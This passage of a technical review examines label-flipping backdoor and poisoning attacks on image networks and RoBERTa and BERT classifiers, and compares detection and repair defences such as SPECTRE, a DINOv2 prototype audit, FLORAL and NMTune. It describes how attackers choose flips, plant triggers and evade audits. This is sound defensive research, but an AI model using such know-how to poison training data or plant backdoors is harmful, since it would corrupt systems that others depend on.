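The control, a ResNet-32 trained on correct labels, has the same architecture, images, number of features and training recipe as the poisoned model, and differs only in its labels. Its near-perfect scores show that a small network trained on class labels can produce excellent features for finding mistakes, so the poisoned model's features are poor because it fit the flipped labels. A comparison with DINOv2 alone could not establish this, because DINOv2 is much larger than a ResNet-32 and has seen far more images.

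The control has some advantage, though, because it trained on the correct label of every test image. It places the dogs with flipped labels among other dogs partly because it learned that those particular images were dogs. A ResNet-32 trained with correct labels on different images would be a fairer comparison and would probably score lower. The main conclusion would still hold, since DINOv2 did well without learning any of the labels.

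Despite the AUROC of 0.546, the poisoned model still classified 89.3% of new, ordinary images correctly, compared with 92.6% for the model trained on correct labels. The AUROC test covers training images, and the flipped images it is meant to detect are the ones that training forced into the wrong class. Most of the damage it picks up is therefore limited to the mislabelled images.

The poisoned model's features lose much of the evidence that the flipped images are dogs, but they gain a structure that separates those images from real cats. Activation clustering, an older defence, can detect this structure because it ignores how well a label fits its image. It splits each labelled class into two clusters and assumes that the smaller one contains the poisoned examples. Within the images labelled "cat", it reached an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's features but only 0.122 on DINOv2's,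 where it ranked most flips as less suspicious than real cats. Dey and Islam attribute this difference to the trigger, which the poisoned model has learned and DINOv2 has not.

### Damage at different depths

Dey and Islam measured only the features just before the head. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, examined all four stages of a ResNet-18 trained with random label noise, apparently also from scratch. For each mislabelled image, they checked whether its features were closer to the average for its labelled class or for its true class. With half the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, 29.0% of mislabelled images were closer to the wrong class in the first stage and 99.7% in the last. The CIFAR-100 figures were similar, at 28.3% and 98.9%.

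Even when few labels are wrong, they can affect the features of almost every mislabelled image. In a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators, about 9% of the labels were wrong, and 99.9% of the mislabelled images were closer to the wrong class in the last stage of a ResNet-34. The effect depends on the architecture. In MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, the figure was 58.4% with the same human labels and 20.9% with half the labels randomly wrong.

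Label noise also distorts the gradients more in later layers. Fan and Li computed the gradient on the same batch with correct and with noisy labels, and divided the size of the difference by the size of the correct gradient. When they raised the noise from 20% to 80%, this ratio rose from 1.6 to 2.1 in the first stage and from 1.8 to 3.8 in the last. Reusing only the early layers of a network would probably carry over less of the damage, but most people who reuse a backbone take its final features.

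Fan and Li's most relevant measurement for a later user is the accuracy of a new linear head on the frozen features, because it is measured on new images. As label noise rose from 20% to 80%, this accuracy, averaged over the four stages, fell from 72.4% to 60.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.8% to 28.5% on CIFAR-100. Wrong labels can therefore make features worse even for images that were never mislabelled. But these noise levels are far above the 3% that FLIP needs, and the averages don't show how much worse the final features became. A small number of chosen label flips might barely reduce the new head's accuracy.

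### Deleting images and retraining

If training on flipped labels makes them harder to detect, a defender might do better to search for them in features that never depended on those labels. Established defences use the poisoned model's own features. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features of each labelled class vary most and flags the images that lie far out along it. SPECTRE builds on this method with statistics that a minority of bad examples cannot easily distort. Jha and colleagues tested such defences against 1,500 flipped labels with the ripple trigger. The attack still succeeded 86.3% of the time after activation clustering and 79.4% after a method based on principal components, similar to spectral signatures. They recommended SPECTRE, which reduced the success rate to 1.7%.

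Dey and Islam reproduced the SPECTRE result and compared the method's drawbacks with those of the prototype audit on features from the small DINOv2. For each method, they deleted the suspicious images and trained a new ResNet-32 on the rest. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Class pair | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | none | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
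| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Truck to deer | prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat | none | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat | prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

On the truck-to-deer attack, SPECTRE and the prototype audit both practically remove the backdoor, but SPECTRE deletes a fifth of the training set. To find at least 90% of the flipped labels, SPECTRE had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, activation clustering 8,630, spectral signatures 11,145 and the prototype audit 69. The audit also needs less computing, because SPECTRE requires a complete training run on the poisoned labels before it can begin, while running the images through DINOv2 took about 8% as long as one training run.

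SPECTRE deletes some of the correct images because it isn't given the class the attacker chose. It has to delete 20% of every class, although almost all the dog-to-cat flips are labeled "cat". When Dey and Islam gave it the target class, it found 82.8% of those flips and lost 1,739 correct images, close to the prototype audit, which found 90% and lost 2,082.

Another practical difficulty with the prototype audit is deciding how many images to delete. Dey and Islam took that number from the neighbour score, by counting the images for which more than half of the neighbours disagreed. Applying the same cut-off of 0.5 to an untrimmed prototype score would have flagged only 61 images on truck to deer and three on dog to cat.

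Even a model trained on correct labels classifies 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, so the attack accounts for about 18 points of the remaining 24.3%. The overlap between dogs and cats helps explain why so much of the attack survives. For 265 of the 5,000 training dogs, at least half of the DINOv2 neighbours are cats, so the neighbour test would not flag one of these dogs if it were relabelled "cat". No truck has that many deer neighbours. The corresponding counts are only 82 for cat to dog and 72 for car to truck, yet attack success after the audit was about 24% on those pairs too. Whether a pair has any such images seems to matter more than how many it has, although Dey and Islam tested only one pair with none.

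All these results assume that the attacker ignores the defence. An attacker who knows which audit to expect can weaken it by choosing label flips that the audit tends to miss.

### When the better detector leaves the worse model

Dey and Islam also tried Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors from a classifier's predicted probabilities. They ran it on the same DINOv2 features, using the classifier's predictions only for images it had not trained on. On the dog-to-cat attack, its AUROC was 0.959, slightly above the prototype audit's 0.951. But when they deleted the same number of images with each method and retrained, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the prototype audit.

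The defender deletes only the top 2,728 images, but AUROC depends on the order of all 50,000. A method can have a high AUROC because it ranks tens of thousands of clearly correct labels below the flipped ones, even if many other correct labels are mixed in with the flips at the top. AUPRC is lower when this happens, and the prototype audit had a much higher AUPRC, 0.727 to 0.353.

AUPRC doesn't perfectly predict how often the attack succeeds after retraining either. A variant of the neighbour score that uses degrees of similarity instead of a count had a higher AUPRC on dog to cat (0.424 against 0.348), but the attack succeeded slightly more often after retraining (56.9% against 53.6%). The attack also succeeded more often with the variant on truck to deer (11.4% against 8.6%). Dey and Islam give no spread for these comparisons, but repeated runs of the prototype audit on dog to cat had a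 standard deviation of 2.5 points, so differences this small may be due to chance. The gap between Confident Learning and the prototype audit is far too large to be due to chance.

There are two reasons to expect some real reversals. First, some flips help the attacker more than others, as the weak backdoor from randomly chosen trucks showed, so an audit could find more flips overall but miss the ones that matter most. Second, it matters which correct images the defender deletes, because a correctly labelled dog that resembles the flipped images helps to counteract them, and deleting it may help the attacker.

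Attack success also rises unevenly with the number of flips that remain. In truck-to-deer experiments by Jha and colleagues, it rose from 12.4% at 150 flips to 54.9% at 300. Dey and Islam's neighbour test caught 91.3% of the 1,500 flips on that pair, leaving about 130, and the attack then succeeded 8.6% of the time. Finding another 200 flips can nearly disable the backdoor if only 300 remain, but makes little difference if 1,000 do. A detection score doesn't reflect these thresholds, so Dey and Islam argue for judging an audit by the model that results from it.

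### How far this applies to pre-trained backbones

Dey and Islam's evidence comes from one small network, one dataset and one working trigger. They also tried a patch in one corner of the image, but it reached only 32.4% attack success without a defence, so they drew no conclusion about defending against it. DINOv2 may be unusually well suited to CIFAR-10, where a nearest-neighbour classifier on its features is 96.3% accurate. On chest X-rays, its features might not group images by diagnosis clearly enough for the audit to work.

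Their ResNet-32 starts from random weights, which matters even more for anyone who fine-tunes a published model. A pre-trained backbone starts with useful features and usually trains for less time and in smaller steps, so the images with flipped labels may move less. But a large backbone has more capacity to memorise individual mistakes. The results from the small network don't show which effect is stronger.

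Experiments on frozen backbones can't show whether poisoned labels damage image features, because training doesn't change the features. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) trained small heads on DINOv2 features of skin lesion photographs. When 40% of labels were flipped at random, average accuracy per class fell from 68.4% to 45.4%. The reported distance between classes also shrank from 10.88 to 4.45, entirely because the flipped labels sorted unchanged vectors into the wrong classes. Measurements of feature damage that compare classes should therefore group images by their correct labels. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) likewise trains heads on noisy labels without updating the backbone.

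For backbones that do change, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a suitable measurement, which it applies to language models. Let H contain the features that a model fine-tuned on correct labels produces for a set of test inputs, one row per input, and let H̃ contain those of the model fine-tuned on wrong labels. After subtracting the mean of each column, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

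CKA = ‖H̃ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖H̃ᵀH̃‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA equals 1 if the two sets of features differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. Comparing the vectors one by one would make such a rotation look like a large change, although a new linear head could easily adapt to it. A low CKA means that the relations between inputs have changed.

A direct test would be to fine-tune all the weights of one pre-trained image model twice, once on correct labels and once on FLIP's. The neighbour test on the training images would then show whether the images with flipped labels had moved in feature space, and CKA on new images would show how widely the features had changed.

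## Flipped labels in a fully fine-tuned text classifier

Bal and colleagues' experiment was closer to ordinary practice than those with frozen backbones or networks trained from scratch. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights that Facebook had pre-trained on a large body of text, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They describe ordinary fine-tuning, so wrong labels could change the backbone as well as the head.

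The reviews come from the standard IMDB collection of 50,000. Bal and colleagues trained the classifier on 20,000 of them for three epochs, in batches of 16, with a small learning rate that fell steadily. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels, measured accuracy on correctly labelled test reviews and averaged the results over five runs.

### Choosing the reviews

To decide which labels to flip, they first fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on the correct labels. They then computed the gradient of its loss with respect to each training review. They call the reviews with the largest gradients the most influential training points, and they flipped the labels of those reviews. Because a review is text, they presumably took the gradient with respect to the vectors that represent its words inside the model.

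The chain rule gives some idea of which reviews this picks out. If J contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the input, then for a linear head

∂L/∂x = JᵀWᵀ(p − y)

The error p − y appears again, this time with the correct label. A review that the clean model classifies correctly with probability 0.99 has an error of 0.01, while one at 0.6 has an error of 0.4. The ranking therefore favours reviews that are difficult for the clean model, such as mixed or sarcastic ones, although J also varies between reviews. (A few of these may already be mislabelled, in which case flipping the label corrects it.) An attacker who flips 10% of the labels, or 2,000, can probably choose mostly difficult reviews, but one who flips 40%, or 8,000, must also relabel many reviews that are plainly positive or negative.

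### Best and final accuracy

The best accuracy is the highest RoBERTa reached on the test reviews during training, and the final accuracy is its accuracy at the end.

| Labels flipped | Best | Final | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9119 | 0.9110 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.9048 | 0.9031 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.8827 | 0.8612 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 0.8675 | 0.8357 | 3.2 |
| 35% | 0.8270 | 0.8053 | 2.2 |
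| 40% | 0.7792 | 0.7717 | 0.8 |

The first 2,000 flips lower final accuracy by less than one point, but the 2,000 flips that take the share of flipped labels from 30% to 40% lower it by 6.4 points.

With 30% of labels flipped, RoBERTa's test accuracy reached 86.75%, then fell 3.2 points as training continued. As with random flips on CIFAR-10, this drop suggests that the model gradually fits the wrong labels and, as it does, begins to misclassify test reviews that resemble the flipped ones.

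At 40% the difference shrinks to 0.8 points, but only because RoBERTa's accuracy is never high, even early in training. Its best is 13 points below the clean model's. The most likely explanation is that wrong labels outnumber correct ones within some groups of similar reviews, so the model learns them as easily as the correct labels. Tracking accuracy on just the flipped training reviews, starting from the first batches, would test this.

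Flipping a small share of the labels can lower test loss. With 10% of labels flipped, RoBERTa's final test loss was 0.231, compared with 0.282 after training on correct labels, although its accuracy was also lower. Wrong labels make a model less confident, as the balance argument predicts, and mistakes made with less confidence add less to the loss. An owner who monitors only the loss might therefore mistake light poisoning for an improvement.

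### How random flips compare

Bal and colleagues did not run a control with the same number of random flips, so it is unclear from their figures how much of the damage comes from choosing which reviews to flip. Other experiments suggest that a large part of it does. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text, and randomly changed up to half the labels.

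Training went through three phases. In the first, called fitting, accuracy rose quickly on both training and validation data. Accuracy then levelled off for several epochs, during which BERT predicted the true class of the mislabelled words. BERT memorised the wrong labels only in the third phase, and validation accuracy fell. The second phase was shorter when more labels were wrong. With 30% of labels wrong, stopping training during the second phase reduced validation performance by only 0.9%.

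Pre-training seems to cause the settling phase, because the same architecture had none when Tänzer and colleagues trained it from random weights. This is some evidence that a pre-trained backbone resists wrong labels better than the small image networks did. That may be true only for text, because a pre-trained ResNet that Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 began to memorise wrong labels immediately.

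In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) tested a higher noise level. They fine-tuned BERT on AG-News, a set of news articles in four classes, with 70% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. Accuracy fell by only about 10%. This is possible because the correct label is still the most common one within each class, at 30% compared with about 23% for each of the three wrong labels.

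At its best, RoBERTa lost 4.4 points to 30% chosen flips, several times what BERT lost to 30% random ones. The contrast is sharper because Tänzer and colleagues found RoBERTa more resistant to random noise than BERT. But BERT was marking names and RoBERTa was judging reviews, and the two tasks are scored differently, so the losses are only roughly comparable. Zhu and colleagues tested random flips on IMDB and describe BERT as robust there too, but they used a different model and stopping rule. The CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier compared the two kinds of flip under equal conditions, and the chosen ones did far more harm. An equally clean comparison for text would require repeating the RoBERTa runs with 8,000 labels flipped at random.

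### Mistakes that follow a rule

Simple labeling rules can cause patterned mistakes without an attacker. Zhu and colleagues also used news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá with labels from such rules. One rule labeled a text "Africa" if it mentioned an African country or capital. The rules mislabeled 50% of the Hausa training set and 33% of the Yorùbá one. On Hausa, accuracy was up to 35% lower than with human labels, a much bigger loss than on AG-News with 70% of labels wrong.

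The losses on individual examples help explain the difference. When Zhu and colleagues stopped training, BERT had a high loss on most randomly mislabelled articles and a low loss on most of the others. Ranking the articles by loss separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.9. The separation was much worse on the Hausa and Yorùbá headlines, which means BERT was fitting correct and incorrect labels at similar rates. A rule that looks for country names makes the same mistake on every headline of a certain kind, and BERT can learn that mistake the same way it learns the real classes.

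The two cases differ in dataset size and model as well as in the type of mistake. The Hausa set has only 2,045 training headlines, against 108,000 articles for AG-News, and Zhu and colleagues used a multilingual version of BERT for it. The small dataset may explain some of the extra damage. Even so, the results on individual losses fit those for chosen flips on images, where the wrong labels also formed a pattern.

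Another result from Tänzer and colleagues suggests that BERT needs a minimum number of examples to learn a pattern. When they removed most of the sentences that contained a particular type of name, BERT did not learn the type at all from fewer than about 25 examples and needed around 100 to do well. On a biomedical dataset, the minimum was closer to 50. If flipped labels behave similarly, an attacker who wants BERT to misjudge every review of a certain film studio would need at least a few dozen reviews that mention it. However, this attacker would be teaching BERT an exception to a common class rather than a rare class, and the threshold could be lower for an exception.

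### Stopping early on unreliable labels

Early stopping means ending training when accuracy on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training, stops improving. Someone whose training labels are wrong probably has wrong validation labels too. Zhu and colleagues showed that this hardly matters when the label noise is random. In all their main experiments, they used a noisy validation set to decide when to stop and still got accurate models.

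A short calculation shows why. Suppose a share r of the validation labels in a two-class task is randomly flipped, and the model's true accuracy is a. The model agrees with a validation label either when both are right or when both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = r + (1 − 2r)a

Measured accuracy rises with a whenever r is below one half, so although it is too low, it peaks when true accuracy does. With r at 0.4, the slope is only 0.2, so a five-point drop in true accuracy lowers measured accuracy by one point, and the validation set has to be large enough for that change to be detectable.

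The formula assumes that the wrong labels are independent of the model's mistakes. Suppose an attacker flips every label in a recognisable group that makes up 40% of both the training and validation sets. A model that predicted every true label would score 60% on the validation set. A model that learned the attacker's rule perfectly would score 100%, so early stopping would pick it, even though only 60% of its answers would be correct.

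RoBERTa's best accuracy during training was measured on the correctly labelled test reviews, so it is the most that early stopping could have achieved, even with a perfect validation set. With 30% of labels flipped, stopping at the best point would have recovered 3.2 of the 7.5 points lost by the end of training. With 40% flipped, it would have recovered less than one of the 14 points lost.

### FLORAL's simulated attacker

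Bal and colleagues designed their experiment to test a defence called FLORAL (Flipping Labels for Adversarial Learning). FLORAL replaces RoBERTa's head with a support vector machine trained on the 768 features that the backbone produces for each review. This SVM classifies a new review x by a weighted vote of the training reviews:

f(x) = sign(Σⱼ λⱼ yⱼ k(x, xⱼ) + b)

Here yⱼ is the label of training review j, coded as +1 or −1, and k(x, xⱼ) = exp(−γ‖x − xⱼ‖²) gives more influence to reviews whose features are similar to x. The constant γ sets how quickly that influence decreases with distance. Training chooses the offset b and the weights λⱼ, and each weight must lie between 0 and a limit C. The support vectors are the reviews with weights above zero. The larger a review's weight, the more the boundary depends on its label.

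FLORAL trains this classifier against a simulated attacker. In each round, the attacker ranks the training reviews by weight and flips the labels of m reviews chosen at random from the top 2m. The classifier then takes one training step using the flipped labels, and FLORAL adjusts the weights so that they still satisfy the SVM's constraints. Training on IMDB ran for 1,000 rounds. Bal and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which the classifier moves first by setting its weights and the attacker responds with the flips that do the most damage given those weights.

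The added flips counter wrong labels by stopping the classifier from relying heavily on any single review, because that review's label may change in the next round. In a two-class task, flipping a label that is already wrong also corrects it. On Moon, a synthetic dataset with two curved classes in a plane, the simulated attacker reversed between 25% and 35% of the original attacker's flips.

On small problems, this game clearly helps. With 25% of labels flipped, FLORAL's final accuracy on Moon was 76.8%, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary SVM. On handwritten ones and sevens it was 83.0% against 74.1%. On the IMDB reviews the advantage almost disappears:

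| Labels flipped | RoBERTa, final | Ordinary SVM on RoBERTa features | FLORAL on RoBERTa features |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9110 | 0.9113 | 0.9113 |
| 10% | 0.9031 | 0.9039 | 0.9039 |
| 30% | 0.8357 | 0.8792 | 0.8801 |
| 40% | 0.7717 | 0.8584 | 0.8636 |

At 40%, FLORAL is 9.2 points more accurate than RoBERTa and the ordinary SVM is 8.7 points more accurate, so nearly all the benefit comes from putting an SVM on these features rather than from the game. Bal and colleagues list the SVM's best accuracy as 0.8574, slightly below its final accuracy, so one of the two figures must be a misprint.

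One of the other defences did worse than no defence, bringing accuracy down to 70.6% at 40% flips. In the version Bal and colleagues used, it replaces a review's label if at least 75% of the 1,000 nearest reviews have the other label. If the flips had been evenly spread, about 60% of the labels in a typical neighbourhood would still have been correct, and the method would have left most labels unchanged. The drop in accuracy suggests that wrong labels dominated some neighbourhoods, which fits the explanation above for RoBERTa's low peak.

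### Which labels shaped the features

The SVM may have done better than RoBERTa because it is a more robust head, or because it had better features from a RoBERTa that had never trained on the flipped labels. Anyone who wants to reuse a poisoned backbone needs to know where the features came from, because the result can show that useful features survive poisoning only if they came from a RoBERTa fine-tuned on flipped labels.

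Bal and colleagues do not say clearly which they used. In their appendix on the RoBERTa training, they write that they took the last-layer features of "the trained model", without specifying which labels it was trained on. In their section on the data, they describe fine-tuning RoBERTa on IMDB and extracting the features before they describe making the flipped labels with a model trained on the clean ones. They therefore probably used a single model, trained on correct labels, for both steps.

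The accuracies are weak evidence for the same conclusion. At 40% flips, an SVM trained on RoBERTa's features and the same flipped labels was wrong on only 14% of test reviews, while RoBERTa was wrong on 23%. If RoBERTa had fitted many of the flipped labels, it would have moved the features of those reviews towards the wrong class, much as the poisoned ResNet-32 did with its flipped dogs, and the SVM would probably have repeated many of RoBERTa's mistakes. The evidence is weak because a smooth SVM might still ignore flips that RoBERTa's head had fitted.

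The paper therefore leaves the question open, though the code that Bal and colleagues released may answer it. If the features did come from the clean model, the correct labels of the same 20,000 reviews had already shaped them, which is help a real defender would not have. A direct test would be to freeze the backbone of the RoBERTa fine-tuned on 40% flipped labels and train a new head on correct labels. The closer the new head's score came to 91%, the less damage the flipped labels would have done to the backbone.

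### How wrong labels get into the backbone

Zhu and colleagues trained BERT on AG-News with 40% random noise, which is about 43,000 wrong labels with no pattern to them, and found that it memorised them when trained long enough. BERT's standard head is linear and takes 768 features as input. A linear boundary between two classes in that space can fit every possible labelling of at most 769 points. The head could not have memorised thousands of arbitrary labels on fixed features, so the backbone must have changed to fit them.

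This argument does not show which layers changed. In the image networks that Fan and Li examined, most mislabelled images moved to the wrong class only in the networks' later stages. A language model may behave similarly, but Tänzer and colleagues studied when a model learns wrong labels, not which layers learn them. Counting is also little help when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. If the flipped reviews share something that a linear head can already read from the features, the head can learn the attacker's pattern with little change to the backbone. Random flips could then change the features more than chosen flips do, while reducing accuracy on the current task less.

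Fine-tuning changes a backbone even when every label is correct. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) contains a proof of this for a simplified model whose backbone and head are both linear. Write the prediction as vᵀBx, where B is the backbone and v the head, and let e be the difference between the prediction and the target. With a squared loss, the gradient for the backbone is proportional to

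e v xᵀ

Training therefore changes B only along directions that occur in the training inputs. An input z at right angles to all of them keeps its old features Bz, while the features of the training inputs and the head both change. The new head may then suit the training inputs but not inputs like z. The proof shows that, when the pre-trained features are good and the new inputs differ greatly from the training ones, full fine-tuning does worse on the new inputs than it could have. Training the head alone first, and then all the weights, reduces the problem.

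That remedy probably works less well with wrong labels. It relies on the head learning the task before backbone training starts, so that e is small and the backbone changes little. But if 40% of labels in a two-class task are randomly flipped, the head can do no better than give the true class a probability of 0.6 for reviews it cannot tell apart. The error is then 0.4 on every correct label and 0.6 on every flipped one. These errors cancel out along the features that the reviews share, but not along the features that distinguish one review from another, where they keep pushing the backbone towards memorising individual labels.

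LoRA restricts this movement, but less severely than its small share of trainable weights suggests. With an inner dimension of 8 and adapters on two matrices in each of RoBERTa-base's 12 layers, training can still adjust 294,912 weights, many more than the 8,000 labels that the attacker flipped at the 40% level. LoRA might slow memorisation, acting a little like early stopping, but having fewer trainable weights would not be enough to prevent it. A pattern of chosen flips should be even easier to fit. Bal, Zhu, Tänzer and their colleagues all describe ordinary fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results how much LoRA would have helped.

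## Mislabelled pre-training data and accuracy on later tasks

The experiments on RoBERTa and on image features did not include a second task, so they did not test for carry-over. In the closest direct tests, researchers train a backbone on partly wrong labels, then fit a new head to it for other tasks. Unlike in the hospital group's case, the wrong labels are usually random, and they enter during pre-training, which starts from random weights instead of a clean model.

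*Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the main experiments of this kind. This is a different Chen from the one behind the traffic-light attack. An extended version, *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), adds a vision transformer, more data and more tasks.

### Wrong classes and swapped captions

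The first set-up used a ResNet-50, a mid-sized convolutional network, trained on ImageNet-1K with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels changed to a random other class. The second used CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), which trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar features. The caption serves as the label, so mislabelling meant swapping captions between randomly chosen pictures. In this set-up, the ResNet-50 learned from YFCC15M, a set of about 15 million captioned photographs, and the ViT-B-16 in the extended version learned from about 27 million.

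The 0% models are not perfectly clean, because large collections of this kind already contain mistakes. The comparisons measure the effect of adding more.

On ImageNet itself, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.96% with no added label errors to 73.11% with 30%. The ViT-B-16's fell further, from 78.70% to 68.12%, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the ViT is less robust. But they trained it for half as many epochs as the ResNet and without label smoothing, so the architecture may not be the only cause.

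### Later tasks and unfamiliar images

For most of the later tasks, Chen and colleagues froze the backbone and trained a new linear head. Fourteen of these tasks are "in-domain", meaning the test images come from the same source as the images used to train the head. These images can look very different from ImageNet, and include satellite photographs and tissue slides. In the "out-of-domain" tests, the head is trained on one kind of image and tested on another. For DomainNet, which covers 345 kinds of object, they trained the head on either photographs or sketches and tested it on the other styles, including paintings and clip art.

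In-domain accuracy was slightly higher when 5% or 10% of the pre-training labels were wrong than when none were, but it fell with more noise. Out-of-domain accuracy fell with any noise, and kept falling as noise increased. With 5% noise, the same DomainNet heads did better on new images of the kind they had learned from and worse on the other kinds. If the university laboratory inherited a backbone pre-trained on slightly noisy labels, it might see no damage when it tested its fracture model on its own scans, and then find that the model did badly on scans from another hospital's machine.

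The extended version also reused the ResNet-50 backbones to locate objects in pictures (detection) and trace their outlines (segmentation) on the COCO dataset. The scores are average precision. Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, Mask R-CNN and SOLOv2 are standard methods for these tasks.

| Wrong labels added | ImageNet accuracy | Faster R-CNN, detection | RetinaNet, detection | Mask R-CNN, segmentation | SOLOv2, segmentation |
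|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.96% | 38.5 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| 5% | 79.18% | 38.6 | 38.4 | 31.4 | 32.7 |
| 10% | 78.61% | 38.6 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 32.4 |
| 20% | 76.27% | 38.4 | 37.9 | 31.2 | 32.0 |
| 30% | 73.11% | 37.9 | 37.0 | 30.3 | 31.4 |

With 30% wrong labels, the backbone's accuracy falls by almost seven points on the task it was trained for, but by only 0.6 to 1.3 points on these later tasks. Most of the gains at 5% wrong labels are 0.1 points, too small to mean much by themselves. But with linear heads, either the 5% or the 10% backbone beat the 0% backbone on every in-domain dataset, which is better evidence that the gains are real.

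Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, but the differences between clean and noisy backbones shrank as more weights changed. With full fine-tuning, the differences were no longer prominent for the ResNet-50 but were still significant for the larger ViT-B-16.

### How the features spread out

To explain why noise helped in one setting and hurt in the other, Chen and colleagues examined the shape of the feature space. Put the features of a set of images into a matrix F, with one row per image. Its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest, measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Write sᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ for each direction's share of the total. The two measures are singular value entropy (SVE) and the largest singular value ratio (LSVR):

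SVE = −Σᵢ sᵢ log sᵢ

LSVR = −log s₁

SVE is high when the features use many directions about equally. LSVR, despite its name, rises as the largest singular value's share falls.

Suppose four images have the features (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two columns of F are perpendicular, so the singular values are their lengths, √18 ≈ 4.24 and √2 ≈ 1.41, with shares of 0.75 and 0.25. With natural logarithms, SVE is 0.56 and LSVR is 0.29. If noisy training instead gave the four images the features (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), both singular values would be 2.83 and both shares 0.5, and SVE and LSVR would each rise to 0.69.

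Both measures rose with pre-training noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that a little noise makes the backbone use more directions, which gives a new head more information to use, while more noise fills those directions with memorised mistakes. They link the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image to the weaker main direction, which raises LSVR.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly correlational. SVE rises both when in-domain accuracy improves and when it worsens, so a high SVE in a downloaded backbone would not show which had happened.

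### NMTune as a repair

Chen and colleagues turned this account into a repair, Noisy Model Tuning (NMTune), for users who cannot retrain the backbone. It puts a small two-layer network between the frozen features F and the new head. The small network produces new features Z, and training minimises

L = cross-entropy + 0.01 × (L_MSE + L_COV + L_SVD)

L_MSE keeps Z close to F, after scaling both. L_COV penalises correlations between different features, which should raise SVE. L_SVD is −σ₁ / Σⱼ σⱼ, computed on Z, so lowering it increases the largest singular value's share of the total and lowers LSVR. The last two terms partly conflict. They could not both be satisfied in the four-image example, which has only two directions, but with hundreds of features Z can have one strong direction and many weaker ones of similar strength.

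The table gives average accuracy on the in-domain tasks. "Plain" means the same two-layer network without the three extra terms.

| Wrong labels added | ImageNet backbone, plain | ImageNet backbone, NMTune | YFCC15M backbone, plain | YFCC15M backbone, NMTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.96% | 75.06% | 66.11% | 67.34% |
| 5% | 73.97% | 74.87% | 66.19% | 67.44% |
| 10% | 73.13% | 74.27% | 65.93% | 66.95% |

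NMTune improves every backbone by about a point, including those with no added errors. The gap between the 0% and 10% backbones hardly changes on ImageNet, from 0.83 to 0.79 points, and grows on YFCC15M, from 0.18 to 0.39 points. On these tasks, NMTune therefore looks like a better way to train a head on any frozen backbone rather than a repair for wrong labels. However, Chen and colleagues report that it narrows the gap between the 0% and 5% backbones on out-of-domain tasks, where the damage is more serious.

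They also tested the three terms separately on the in-domain tasks. L_COV alone raised the accuracy of the 0% ImageNet backbone from 73.96% to 74.41%, but L_SVD alone lowered it to 72.21%. Since L_SVD is meant to help with unfamiliar images, an out-of-domain test would have been more informative.

NMTune also improved several public models. On DomainNet, it raised the out-of-domain accuracy of Swin-L, a large vision transformer, from 50.88% with a linear head to 52.35%. But nobody has a version of Swin-L trained on the same images with perfect labels, so we can't tell from this gain whether label noise had lowered the model's accuracy.

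### What a network learns from random labels

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) made every pre-training label random. In one experiment, they trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images that they had randomly assigned to five classes. They then attached a new head and trained all the weights on 25,000 different CIFAR-10 images with correct labels. The network learned the second task faster than one that started from random weights.

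Part of the explanation is that an image affects the weights whatever its label is. The gradient for a neuron in the first layer is a multiple of its input, so the weights pick up something about how the inputs vary. Maennel and colleagues proved this for a simplified case. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and describe each one by its coordinates along the principal directions, the perpendicular directions in which inputs vary most, next most and so on. Reversing the sign of coordinate i leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. The labels are unrelated to the inputs and the initial weights favour no direction, so the reversal makes no difference to them either. The distribution of the trained weights must then also stay the same when coordinate i changes sign. For a first-layer weight vector w and two different directions i and j, this gives

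E[wᵢwⱼ] = E[(−wᵢ)wⱼ] = −E[wᵢwⱼ]

where E is the average over training runs. Only zero equals its own negative, so the weights are uncorrelated along these directions. The weights therefore have the same principal directions as the inputs, which Maennel and colleagues call alignment.

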